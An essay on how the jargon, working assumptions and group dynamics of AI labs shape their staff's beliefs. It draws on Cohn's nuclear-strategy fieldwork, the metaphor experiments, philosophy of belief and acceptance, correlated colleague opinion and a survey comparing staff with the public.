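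If lab staff are like beer reviewers in this respect, their vocabulary should partly reveal when they joined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts its notes on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix, and about half of the company's staff joined after it rewrote the policy that February. Longer-serving staff may still talk about ASLs while recruits use newer terms. But unlike beer reviewers, lab staff have managers and salaries, so they have more reason to keep up with changes in the official language.

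### What the words leave out

Cohn's account is more useful for understanding vocabulary's effect on attention than its role in group membership. As she became better at the strategists' language, she found it harder to express her own concerns. "Peace" was not part of the vocabulary, and anyone who used the word sounded like a naive activist. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side. She had arrived determined to remember the reality behind the abstractions, yet she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

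Cohn gives the example of an analyst who argued that striking first would be irrational if each side had only single-warhead missiles. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one enemy missile, so it would use up its own missiles faster than it destroyed the enemy's and end up "worse off" than its victim. This is correct as a count of missiles, but the victim's country would have suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions while the attacker's was untouched. Cohn concludes that the argument made sense only because it was about the weapons and ignored the people.

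The language also made her less afraid. She thought this was partly because learning it took so much effort and partly because mastering it made her feel in control. Speakers also took the perspective of the weapons' users rather than their victims. She enjoyed using the language too, as did nearly everyone she watched, whether hawks or doves.

Unlike the nuclear strategists, leaders of AI labs talk openly about catastrophe and extinction, so their staff are less likely to forget that people could die. But the ASLs, Critical Capability Levels and OpenAI's thresholds all describe the model and its safeguards, much as the strategists' terms described the missiles. A team can spend a month working out whether a model has passed a threshold without discussing who agreed to let the company approach it. That is a reasonable division of labor if someone else in the company is discussing consent.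 Cohn's strategists also considered such questions valid but outside their expertise.

Cohn's evidence is limited because she was a critic of nuclear policy before she arrived, chose her own examples, and had no comparison group. The language may also have affected her less than the year she spent among likeable people who regarded nuclear planning as normal. She doubted that plainer words would have helped much, because the theory behind the language was just as abstract. Learning the language also had benefits, such as letting her ask questions about who really makes nuclear policy that she could not have asked from outside.

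In 2025 OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuading people out of its Preparedness Framework. It now addresses persuasion in other ways, such as through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. If official categories direct attention, OpenAI's safety staff should have begun to mention persuasion less often when asked about the most serious risks, even though the technology had not become less persuasive. No published evidence shows whether this happened.

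### Beasts, viruses and belief

The best-known evidence that a word can change opinions comes from experiments on metaphor. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. Most students said the statistics had influenced them most, and only 3% named the metaphor.

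A second experiment changed just one word and produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%. In a third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, and the difference disappeared, so the metaphor apparently had to describe crime to have an effect. In another experiment, people said what they would investigate before giving advice, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. This supports the claim about attention, because the metaphor affected which facts people wanted to see, though not when it came at the end of the report.

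Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They added a neutral version that described crime as a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's preferences before and after reading. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word they saw. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 participants, the average score on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 2 (all enforcement) was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

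The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the answer options had changed meaning. Both teams had counted "neighborhood watch" programs as enforcement, but when Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked a new group to rate the option from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the average was 37, down from 59 in an earlier survey. With neighborhood watch counted as reform, the metaphor effect appeared in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. Recoding an answer after a failed replication is a reason for suspicion, especially as the earlier rating came from only 35 people. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky again found an effect in a new experiment without the disputed option, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and better education.

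A single metaphor may therefore shift some people's preferences a little, under conditions that researchers don't fully understand. This is weak support for the idea that lab vocabulary changes beliefs about AI. The participants had no previous opinion about Addison, read one paragraph, and answered at once. A lab employee hears the same terms for years, which could make the effect stronger, but also knows the subject well and hears colleagues argue about it, which could make it weaker. The experiments also measured which policies people preferred, not how likely they thought crime was to keep rising, which would be a closer parallel to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

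Of the three claims, the one about membership has the strongest evidence, although the best study measured style rather than jargon. The claim about attention is plausible but depends heavily on one observer's memories. The claim that terms by themselves change belief has little support, and people's words and views don't always change together. The federal judges who studied economics, for example, kept their new voting habits longer than their new vocabulary.

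Cohn's experience suggests that a term can affect someone's reasoning without changing what they believe. She writes that she never consciously believed in a "surgically clean" nuclear strike, one that would destroy the enemy's weapons without killing many people, but she used arguments that worked only if such strikes were possible. At times she got excited about a new military argument for never using nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was appalled that the moral argument had not seemed enough. When she managed to identify the assumptions that two rival proposals shared, she felt she had discovered something, then realized she had known it before she came.

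## Accepting a working assumption without believing it

Cohn's arguments about "surgically clean" nuclear strikes are an example of what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. AI labs and safety organizations could hardly operate without it. A team scheduling next year's work cannot wait to find out how fast AI will improve, so its members accept a working assumption and plan around it. A new employee who reasons from that assumption every day can sound exactly like someone who believes it.

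### Two attitudes to one claim

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined believing a claim as tending to feel that it is true when one thinks about it. He defined accepting a claim as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. Someone whose friend offers them $1,000 to believe that it will rain tomorrow can't come to believe it for the money, but they can plan tomorrow's picnic as though it will rain.

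Later philosophers kept the distinction between belief and acceptance but dropped most of the talk about feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman list the usual contrasts in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary. It aims at usefulness rather than truth, responds to practical goals rather than evidence, and has no degrees. It may also apply in only one context, while belief stays the same across contexts. For example, a trial lawyer who believes a client is guilty can leave the guilt out of the closing argument.

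The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. In one of his examples, someone planning a building project can get only a range of costs from each contractor, and budgets as though every bill will come in at the top of its range. The same person would guess lower if betting on the actual total. In another example, a soldier writes a letter expressing doubt that he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there, because he can't plan it otherwise.

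Bratman gives five kinds of reason for accepting a claim: to keep one's reasoning simple, to guard against the more serious of two errors, to cooperate with others, to be loyal to a friend, and to have a premise to start planning from. Cooperation is probably the most common reason at an AI lab, because fifty people can't divide up a project if each is planning for a different future.

People can also believe a claim without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Bratman's case of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but won't rely on it until they have checked it, because a fall would be so bad. Safety testing at a lab often works like this. An engineer can be fairly sure that a new model is harmless and still refuse to plan its release on that basis until the test results are in.

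### Planning on a claim that is probably false

Suppose a researcher at a lab has a credence of 0.4 in the claim "less careful developers will build this anyway". The researcher has to decide whether to help build a careful version first. If the claim is true, helping does 10 units of good. If it is false, helping does 4 units of harm, because the lab will have created a danger that nobody else would have. Staying out of it scores 0 either way. The average result of helping is

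0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6

so the researcher should help, despite thinking the claim more likely false than true. For any credence c, helping is the better choice when 10c is greater than 4(1 − c), which means when c is above 4/14, or about 0.29.

Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that ordinary beliefs and goals explain Bratman's examples without any need for acceptance. The person with the building project believes that very high bills are possible and badly wants to avoid running out of money, which is enough to explain the cautious budget. Paglieri would likewise say that a credence of 0.4 and the two payoffs fully explain the researcher's choice. He is right about a single decision, but the researcher's team will make hundreds more. Acceptance is useful there because treating the claim as settled is much easier than multiplying by 0.4 each time.

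That shortcut is also risky, because a premise that is good enough for one decision may not be for another. For example, the team might later consider skipping a month of safety tests to release its model before a rival does. Releasing early gains 2 units if less careful developers really are coming and loses 4 if they aren't. At the same credence of 0.4, the average result is −1.6, and skipping the tests would make sense only at a credence above 0.67. A team that has got used to saying "they'll build it anyway" may skip them without noticing that this decision needs much stronger grounds than the earlier one.

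The payoffs need as much scrutiny as the probability. If the harm from helping is 8 units instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 0.44 and the researcher should stay out. A newcomer could therefore agree with colleagues about what rivals will do and still disagree with the plan. Organizations that debate only the probability leave the payoffs to whoever first estimated them.

Acting on this claim can also make it true. If each of four labs regards the other three as less careful, and each builds the model because it assumes the others will, all four will see that assumption confirmed. Their staff might reasonably become more confident in the claim afterward, but the outcome wouldn't show what would have happened if one or two labs had held back.

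People sometimes work from claims they doubt. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a researcher, Ellie, who defends a theory, plans her research around it and even asserts that it is right, although she doesn't believe it. Fleisher thinks inquiry needs people like Ellie because somebody has to pursue theories that are not currently the most probable. This is a good defense of a safety researcher who works on an unpopular approach, but a weaker defense of staff who adopt their lab's view, because the benefit comes from different people pursuing different theories.

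### How "we think" can be true when nobody thinks it

Cohen held that when people say a community or nation believes something, they are using a figure of speech to mean that most of its members, or most of its official representatives, believe it. Organizations have no feelings, so by his definition of belief they can accept claims but not believe them.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued since *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that counting how many members hold a belief is the wrong way to tell whether the group holds it. In one of her examples, Joe says "Lovely day!" to Karen to be pleasant, and Karen agrees out of politeness. They meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be reporting correctly what the pair think, whatever each of them privately thinks of the weather.

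Gilbert explains such cases by joint commitment. The members of a group openly show that they are ready to commit themselves together to believing something "as a body". From then on, in the relevant settings, each has to speak and act as if they were part of one person who believes it. No member can cancel the commitment alone, and if one contradicts the claim while speaking as a member, the others have standing to object. A member may still say, "Personally, I doubt it." Gilbert and Pilchman note that people join such commitments for various reasons, including to end the discussion or to please somebody powerful.

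This can easily happen at a lab. Ten researchers might each think there is a 40% chance that less careful developers will build a certain model. If one of them says in a meeting that rivals will obviously build it, and the others murmur agreement, then on Gilbert's account "We think they'll build it anyway" becomes true of the team, even though each of them thinks rivals probably won't. A government official who heard that sentence from all ten might count ten expert judgments that rivals will build the model.

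A group can also authorize its leader to decide its views. The members then share a commitment to whatever the leader says in the right context, even if they don't know what was said. If Anthropic's staff treat Amodei's talks this way, an employee who missed last week's talk could be committed to a new position on China without having heard it. Nobody has studied whether they do, and the public disagreements among AI staff in 2026 suggest that any such authority has limits.

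Gilbert thinks these commitments can restrain thought as well as speech. In her view, a collective belief among scientists can inhibit someone from "pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view" and incline them to ignore contrary evidence (quoted in Andersen 2017). She adds that colleagues may ostracize a person who breaks the commitment.

Critics object that this account attributes beliefs to groups too easily. In *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking causes cancer but openly agree, for financial reasons, that the company's position is that it doesn't. They then publish and defend that position. By the test of joint acceptance, the company believes that smoking is safe, but it is more natural to say that the company is lying. This is a strong objection to joint acceptance as a complete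 theory of group belief, but it doesn't undermine Gilbert's description of what happens in meetings. It also raises the question of whether the members of a lab that says "we think" adopted the claim in order to plan or in order to get outsiders to believe it.

Some philosophers argue that Gilbert describes group acceptance rather than group belief, a view she disputes in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002). The two sides mostly agree about what the members of such a group do, so an outsider can interpret a lab's statements without deciding which side is right.

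### Four tests

If belief stays the same across settings but acceptance can vary, we can distinguish them by looking at what a person does when the plan is not at stake. The table compares a researcher who believes the claim about less careful developers with one who accepts it only for work.

| Test | Someone who believes it | Someone who only accepts it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
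| A bet | Pays 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true | Stops at 40 cents | The claim needs a deadline and a judge; people may bet out of loyalty |
| Private choices | Makes personal plans that rely on the claim | Makes plans that ignore it | Sensible precautions can look the same in both cases |
| Advice to a friend | Tells a friend to rely on it | Tells a friend it is an open question | The friend may be a possible recruit |
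| Another setting | Still argues from it when asked about a different problem | Drops it easily | A quick thinker can drop a belief for the sake of argument |

The bet is the most precise test. On the standard approach, a person's credence in a claim is the most they would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. But credence isn't quite the same as belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone with a ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. The tests therefore work best when a person's answers at work differ widely from their answers elsewhere.

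Bets on catastrophe need a different design, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. Ignoring interest, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will destroy civilization by 2031 should be willing to take $100 today and promise to repay up to $200 in 2031 if it hasn't. Someone who often predicts doom but refuses those terms may not believe the prediction, or may refuse because they dislike debt.

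Belief is worth testing in more than one way. The philosopher William Alston observed that we measure belief by how confident people feel mainly because confidence is easy to assess. Belief also consists in other dispositions, such as how often and how readily someone uses a claim as a premise. These usually vary with confidence, but a person who has accepted a claim for work may use it constantly while having little confidence in it.

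Someone may work all day on a plan that assumes AI will be doing most human jobs within five years, yet pay into a pension they won't touch for thirty. They may still think the assumption is probably true. If saving wastes 1 unit when the assumption is true and gains 3 when it is false, saving is sensible for anyone less than 75% sure of it, and the pension is evidence only that they are below that threshold. Stronger evidence of disbelief would be a younger cousin asking them whether to begin ten years of medical training and getting an answer that didn't mention AI.

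A harder case is the employee who gives a probability of 0.9 at work and 0.4 to an old friend, and seems sincere both times. They may be hiding a doubt from colleagues, or the house view may be what the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen calls a "groupish" belief. Unlike a mundane belief, such as where the light switch is, a groupish belief serves its purpose if it signals membership of a group, whether or not it is true. An employee could hold the house view this way without pretending and without having chosen it as a premise. The tests would show that the claim doesn't guide their life outside the lab, but not which explanation is correct.

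Some newcomers have no opinion of their own to uncover. A recruit who first considered what rival developers would do in their first planning meeting will give the team's answer at work, and probably to a friend, because it is the only answer they have. They would pass most tests of belief. How easily a good counterargument changed their mind would be more informative than how much they would pay for a bet on the answer.

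An employee who stopped defending a unilateral pause as soon as Anthropic dropped it in 2026 can also be interpreted more kindly if they had only accepted the pause as a working assumption. In that case, they did nothing wrong by planning around the new policy once it changed. The switch becomes suspicious only if they insist that they believed each position when they defended it.

### Whether long acceptance turns into belief

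An employee can accept a premise for the purposes of their work and, some years later, find that they believe it. The argument that this will usually happen has several steps, and each is open to doubt.

The shift from accepting a claim to believing it begins with attention. Accepting a claim partly means no longer asking whether it is true, so the employee spends years on what follows from it and very little time on the evidence against it. People can't simply decide to believe something, but they can influence what they see. Gilbert and Pilchman mention a husband who wants to believe that his wife doesn't flirt, and so turns away whenever a man approaches her. A busy employee may overlook contrary evidence even without wanting to believe the claim. But working from a premise is often a good way to find out that it is false, just as someone who budgets for the highest possible bills will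 eventually see what the bills actually are. This objection is convincing for forecasts about next year's models, but much less so for claims that events can't test, such as Anthropic's premise that its existence lowers total risk.

The argument also assumes that reasoning from a claim and saying it aloud make it feel truer, an effect psychologists have tested for in experiments on advocacy. Cohen defines belief as a lasting tendency to feel that a claim is true. That definition is doubtful. The philosopher Leslie Stevenson gives the example of a widowed person who feels that their spouse is in the house while knowing that the spouse is dead. Similarly, a slogan heard at many meetings might feel right to someone who, on reflection, would say it was probably wrong.

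The argument also assumes that people eventually fail to keep accepting a premise separate from believing it. Soter's *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* describes acceptance as keeping a belief from guiding thought and action as it usually would, and compares this to regulating emotions. If that is right, an employee who doubts the premise has to suppress the doubt every working day, and giving up the doubt would be easier. Yet lawyers keep this up for whole careers without coming to believe that all their clients are innocent. It helps that they switch sides between cases, face an opponent in court, and go home to people who don't care about the verdict. Lab employees always argue the same side, and those whose friends and partners also work in AI may have few settings where the premise doesn't apply.

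Finally, the new belief has to replace an old one, unless the person had no view before. Gilbert and Pilchman think it plausible that someone with no earlier view will personally come to believe what the group believes, though they stress that this isn't logically necessary. Recruits from the AI safety community often arrive with firm opinions, so this applies better to an accountant or a salesperson than to an experienced safety researcher.

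The argument is therefore most persuasive for a newcomer who has no prior views, whose social circle is made up of colleagues, and who is working from a claim that events can't test. It is quite weak for an experienced researcher planning around a forecast that events will soon test. An organization could check whether acceptance is turning into belief by repeating the bets. If an employee's price for the ticket rises from 40 cents to 70 over two years while comparable people elsewhere still pay 40, either acceptance has been turning into belief or the employee has seen better evidence.

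### Labeling assumptions as assumptions

An organization can make this drift less likely by writing down what its assumptions are for. An entry in a planning document might read like this (the details are invented):

> For scheduling training runs in 2027, we assume that less careful developers will build this kind of model within a year. In October, staff estimates of the probability that this is true ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, with a median of 0.4. We do not use this assumption to decide how long to test before release. We will drop it if our main rivals sign a binding agreement to wait. The assumption lapses on June 30 unless somebody renews it.

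The stated purpose and restriction keep people from carrying the premise into a decision with different payoffs. The credences let a newcomer see that colleagues who plan on the claim may well doubt it. The condition for dropping the claim makes clear that the question is still open, and the expiry date means somebody has to argue for the claim again. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper includes some of these elements, but the assumptions that matter most in daily work may appear only in a slide or a Slack message.

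Staff also need to label working assumptions as assumptions when they speak. "We're planning on short timelines" is about as quick to say as "timelines are short", and it leaves listeners free to disagree. Managers can also say "Personally, I doubt it" about some part of the plan in front of new staff, who will otherwise have to guess whether the group allows people to voice doubts.

Leaders may worry that people won't work hard for a claim they only assume. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher answers a similar objection from philosophers, that his researchers are "spineless" and lack a stable commitment to their views. Bratman's soldier offers some reassurance, since he planned his tour even though he doubted that he would live through the day. Still, it is probably easier to ask people to give up weekends for a certainty than for a 40% chance, and a company in a hurry will be tempted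 to leave out the probability.

Labeling a claim as a working assumption or a belief matters most when staff speak to outsiders. Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, defends researchers who assert cutting-edge theories despite good reasons to doubt them, because committed advocacy is a normal part of research. But a senator at a hearing may not know how to discount such advocacy, as colleagues at a seminar do. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's stricter standard, that scientists should give society probabilities for hypotheses without endorsing any of them. This is a reasonable rule for testimony, though nobody could run a lab that way, because teams need fixed premises to coordinate. If a legislator asks whether less careful developers will build a dangerous model anyway, an employee can reply, "My team plans as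 if they will, and I'd put it at 40%."

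## When a newcomer's change of mind counts as learning

A researcher who becomes more confident in a lab's working assumption over two years there has learned something if evidence or arguments caused the change and the researcher gave them no more weight than they deserved. It wasn't learning if two years at the lab would have raised the researcher's confidence just as much had the assumption been false.

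### What insiders see first

On some questions, staff have better evidence than anyone outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unpublished data showing, for example, that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Employees could watch this happen before outsiders could read about it. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working about six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Although the amount of code is a poor measure of its value, a newcomer who spends a month there, perhaps using a model that the company hasn't released, has good reason to revise a forecast they made before joining.

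Newcomers also hear better arguments. Their colleagues may have spent years on a question that a newcomer has considered for a few evenings, and can often answer an objection immediately. A junior doctor can reasonably accept a senior colleague's diagnosis, partly because senior doctors find out whether their patients recover. Nobody at an AI lab has had comparable feedback on predictions of catastrophe, so deference makes more sense on questions where colleagues' predictions have been tested many times, such as how much a larger training run will improve a model.

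Evidence available only inside a lab is also much more useful for judging some parts of the lab's view than others. An unreleased model that can run a research project alone is strong evidence about how soon AI will speed up research, but hardly any evidence that the company's existence lowers total risk. A recruit who changes their mind about both after seeing the model demonstrated has probably learned only about how soon research will speed up.

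In an online discussion of jobs at AI labs, a commenter thinking about joining Anthropic suggested three reasons why staff might share an organization's outlook: like-minded people choose to work there, they change each other's minds in discussion, and part of them wants to keep the income. If people found the commenter's views surprisingly close to Anthropic's after a year, the commenter expected selection and discussion to be the main causes, and considered the effect of discussion broadly good. They also expected a record of independence to protect them from the influence of money.

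Another participant replied that people who think they can resist groupthink are often wrong. They also made the better point that a newcomer who isn't swayed by money will still talk every day to colleagues who may be. Discussion spreads opinions whether people formed them from evidence or self-interest, so talking a question through doesn't guarantee that anyone learned anything.

### How much twenty colleagues' agreement should count

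A newcomer often can't check a claim directly and has to decide how much weight to give colleagues' belief in it. Suppose the newcomer starts with a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and each colleague is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent endorsement then multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of 2. One endorsement raises the odds to 1 to 2, and two raise them to 1 to 1, a credence of 0.5. Twenty would raise them to about 262,000 to 1.

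Nobody should become that certain because twenty people in one building agree. They have read the same documents and talked to each other, so if one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same way. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which *n* measurements have errors that correlate at *r*. Together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent measurements. With twenty colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The whole office should count for slightly less than two strangers who worked out the answer separately.

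| Correlation between colleagues' errors | Independent opinions that twenty are worth | Newcomer's credence, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Over 0.99999 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.35 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the formula never gives more than 1/r, or two independent opinions, however large *n* gets. Even 5,000 colleagues could therefore not raise the newcomer's credence above 0.5.

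The formula is only a rough guide here, because it applies exactly to averages of measurements, such as readings from twenty thermometers from the same faulty batch, and only loosely to endorsements. It also depends on the correlation between people's *errors*, which nobody has measured at an AI lab. If twenty competent accountants agree about a sum because they all got it right, their agreement is no reason to discount them.

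Labs sometimes rely on counting colleagues' opinions. In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If the errors of those 16 people correlated at 0.5, their judgments were equivalent to those of about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation may have been lower, since people who try a model on different work have some separate evidence, but the 16 shared an employer and probably many assumptions about what a junior researcher does. METR also pointed out that one of them never directly said that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace such a researcher within three months, given modest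 improvements to the tools around it.

When agreement is the norm, a colleague who disagrees deserves extra attention. Suppose staff endorse a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false, because most of them would repeat it anyway. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.2 (0.95/0.80), while each refusal to endorse it divides them by 4 (0.20/0.05). It would take about eight independent endorsements to cancel out one refusal, and more if the endorsements were correlated. A newcomer who hears one respected researcher say that the house view is wrong, and dismisses it because everybody else agrees, has probably given the agreement too much weight relative to the dissent.

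### Sound reasoning from a lopsided stock of arguments

A newcomer who checks colleagues' reasons only partly avoids the problem that their opinions are correlated. A valid argument is still valid if twenty people copied it from one another, but the newcomer can check only the arguments that somebody mentions.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists found that people who discussed a question in a group often moved further in the direction they already leaned. One explanation was that members wanted to compare well with the others. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur of the University of Michigan thought that the arguments people heard caused most of the shift. If a group leans one way, its members together know more arguments for that side. Each member knows only some of these before the discussion, hears the rest during it, and reasonably becomes more confident.

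Burnstein and Vinokur tested this in 1975 with dilemmas about how much risk an imaginary person should take. They told some participants what others had chosen. Those who then wrote arguments about the same dilemma shifted their choices, while those who had to write about a different dilemma did not. Apparently, knowing what other people thought changed someone's mind only if they had a chance to think of reasons for it. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both explanations were partly right and that arguments usually had the larger effect.

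An example with invented numbers shows how careful people can go wrong together. Suppose there are twelve equally strong arguments about whether a lab should release its models widely, six on each side. Each argument in favor multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5, so someone who knew all twelve would have a credence of 0.5. Between them, the lab's staff know five of the arguments in favor and two of those against. A recruit arrives knowing none of them, with a credence of 0.5, and hears all seven over the first year. The odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the recruit's credence rises to 0.77, even though nobody has lied, hidden an argument or made a mistake in logic.

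In Burnstein and Vinokur's theory, an argument moves people more when it is new to them. A recruit should therefore shift faster than someone who has heard the same points for years, even if the recruit is no more gullible. The theory also implies that recruits can move their colleagues by bringing arguments the lab hasn't heard. In a 1978 study, Vinokur and Burnstein formed groups from two opposed camps, and the camps moved toward each other. But a lone recruit in a group of twenty will usually hear many more new arguments than they supply.

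A stock of arguments can also be lopsided because the evidence favors one side. Geologists, for example, know far more good arguments for a round Earth than for a flat one. So a newcomer can't conclude that a lab is biased just because most of the arguments they hear there point the same way. A better check is to look for good arguments that outsiders make and colleagues can't answer. In 2023, for example, a new employee at Anthropic could have asked whether deep access to another lab's models would be enough for Anthropic's research. The employee would have learned something from a good answer, and would have found a gap in the stock of arguments if colleagues had never considered the question.

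### Offers from two labs

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was troubled by a belief he had acquired as a student at Oxford. He had come to accept that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean, while others depend on how the world is. He had chosen Oxford over Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught and where most students of his generation rejected that distinction. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), Cohen wrote that this difference could hardly be an accident. He seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

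He could give arguments for his view, but if he had gone to Harvard, he would have known equally impressive arguments against it. He went on believing in the distinction even though his only reason for thinking Oxford's arguments were better was that they persuaded him.

A recruit with offers from two AI labs can face this puzzle before choosing. Suppose staff at one invented lab, Northgate, think that releasing powerful models widely makes the world safer, and staff at another, Southgate, think it makes the world more dangerous. The recruit now has a credence of 0.5 that wide release makes the world safer. From talking to friends who took similar jobs, the recruit expects that credence to be about 0.8 after a year at Northgate and 0.3 after a year at Southgate.

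Probability theory limits how much of this can be learning. If someone expects to change their mind only by learning, their credence today should equal the average credence they expect to have later. The evidence may surprise them in either direction, but if they expect to end up at 0.8 on average, they should be at 0.8 now. If a year at either lab would be pure learning, the recruit should have a credence of both 0.8 and 0.3 today, which is impossible. So at least one of the two years would change the recruit's mind by some means other than learning.

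The recruit can't tell from this which lab is at fault, or whether both are. The friends' experience may also be misleading, because people who already liked wide release would have been more likely to choose Northgate. A fair prediction has to be based on how much each friend's views changed, not on the views they ended up with.

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do after making a discovery like Cohen's. Roger White, in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), argues that the history of a belief poses no special threat to it. People hold many well-founded beliefs by luck. Someone who happens to check their phone and sees that a friend's flight is late would otherwise have believed it was on time, but that is no reason to doubt the airline's message. On White's account, learning where a belief came from matters when it reveals something else, such as that the source is unreliable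 or that equally good judges disagree.

Adam Elga distinguishes between two kinds of luck in "Lucky to Be Rational", an unpublished paper from 2008. A person can be lucky in the evidence they come across, which is harmless, as in the case of the late flight. They can also be lucky in how they respond to evidence, which is more worrying. If Northgate's recruits see test results that Southgate's never see, they are lucky in their evidence and can stay confident. But suppose both labs' recruits see the same results, and a year at Northgate teaches people to weigh the benefits of public scrutiny heavily, while a year at Southgate teaches them to do the same for the risk of misuse. Recruits at both labs will feel that their own weighting is obviously right, but they can't use that feeling to show that they joined the lab with the better judgment.

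Katia Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) proposes a more general test, under which people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the reasoning in doubt, so a Northgate employee can't dismiss Southgate's staff as bad judges just on the grounds that they are wrong about wide release. The test also prevents too much doubt, because being unable to prove that your judgment is reliable isn't in itself a reason to think it mistaken. If it were, we would have to give up most of our beliefs, including those based on what we see.

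Vavova's test works well for forecasts. If Northgate's staff have predicted three years in a row that models would improve more slowly than they did, a new employee has an independent reason to doubt the next such prediction. The test is less helpful for premises without a track record, where the best independent evidence is often disagreement. If Southgate's researchers are as able and well informed as Northgate's and reach the opposite conclusion, at least one group has misjudged the question, and the Northgate recruit has no neutral reason to think it is Southgate. The recruit should then keep their credence closer to 0.5 than either group would like.

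The puzzle does not arise when the labs agree. A recruit who would have come to expect rapid progress in AI at either lab has no reason to worry about having picked the wrong one. The relevant comparison is then with a job outside the industry, where people might expect something quite different.

### A survey of staff and the public

Anthropic asked its staff and the American public many of the same questions in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, and 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

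The surveys differed somewhat, according to a detailed Korean summary by 박정환, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. These adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, which made up 12 to 21% of the total depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Counting the public's "don't know" answers as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure to between 31% and 34%. Some staff would presumably also have chosen "don't know" if they could.

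1,334 staff from every department responded. The company then had between 2,500 and 5,000 employees, so the response rate was probably between 27% and 53%. Staff who didn't respond may be less enthusiastic about AI, but this can't explain much of the gap. If only a third responded, and just 70% of the others expected a Nobel-level discovery, 77% of the whole company would still expect one.

The percentages exaggerate how far apart the two groups' credences are. An employee with a credence of 0.55 and another with 0.99 would both naturally answer that AI will get there by 2030. Suppose credences in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, and everyone above 0.5 says yes. Then average credences of about 0.46 among the public and 0.70 among staff would produce the survey's 39% and 91%. A 52-point gap between the answers could therefore come from a 24-point gap between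 average credences.

The agreement about present abilities counts against the simplest version of the benign explanation. If staff were more optimistic mainly because they had seen stronger models, they should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. But they may have been thinking of released models when they answered, or they may have learned more about how fast AI is improving than about how good it is now.

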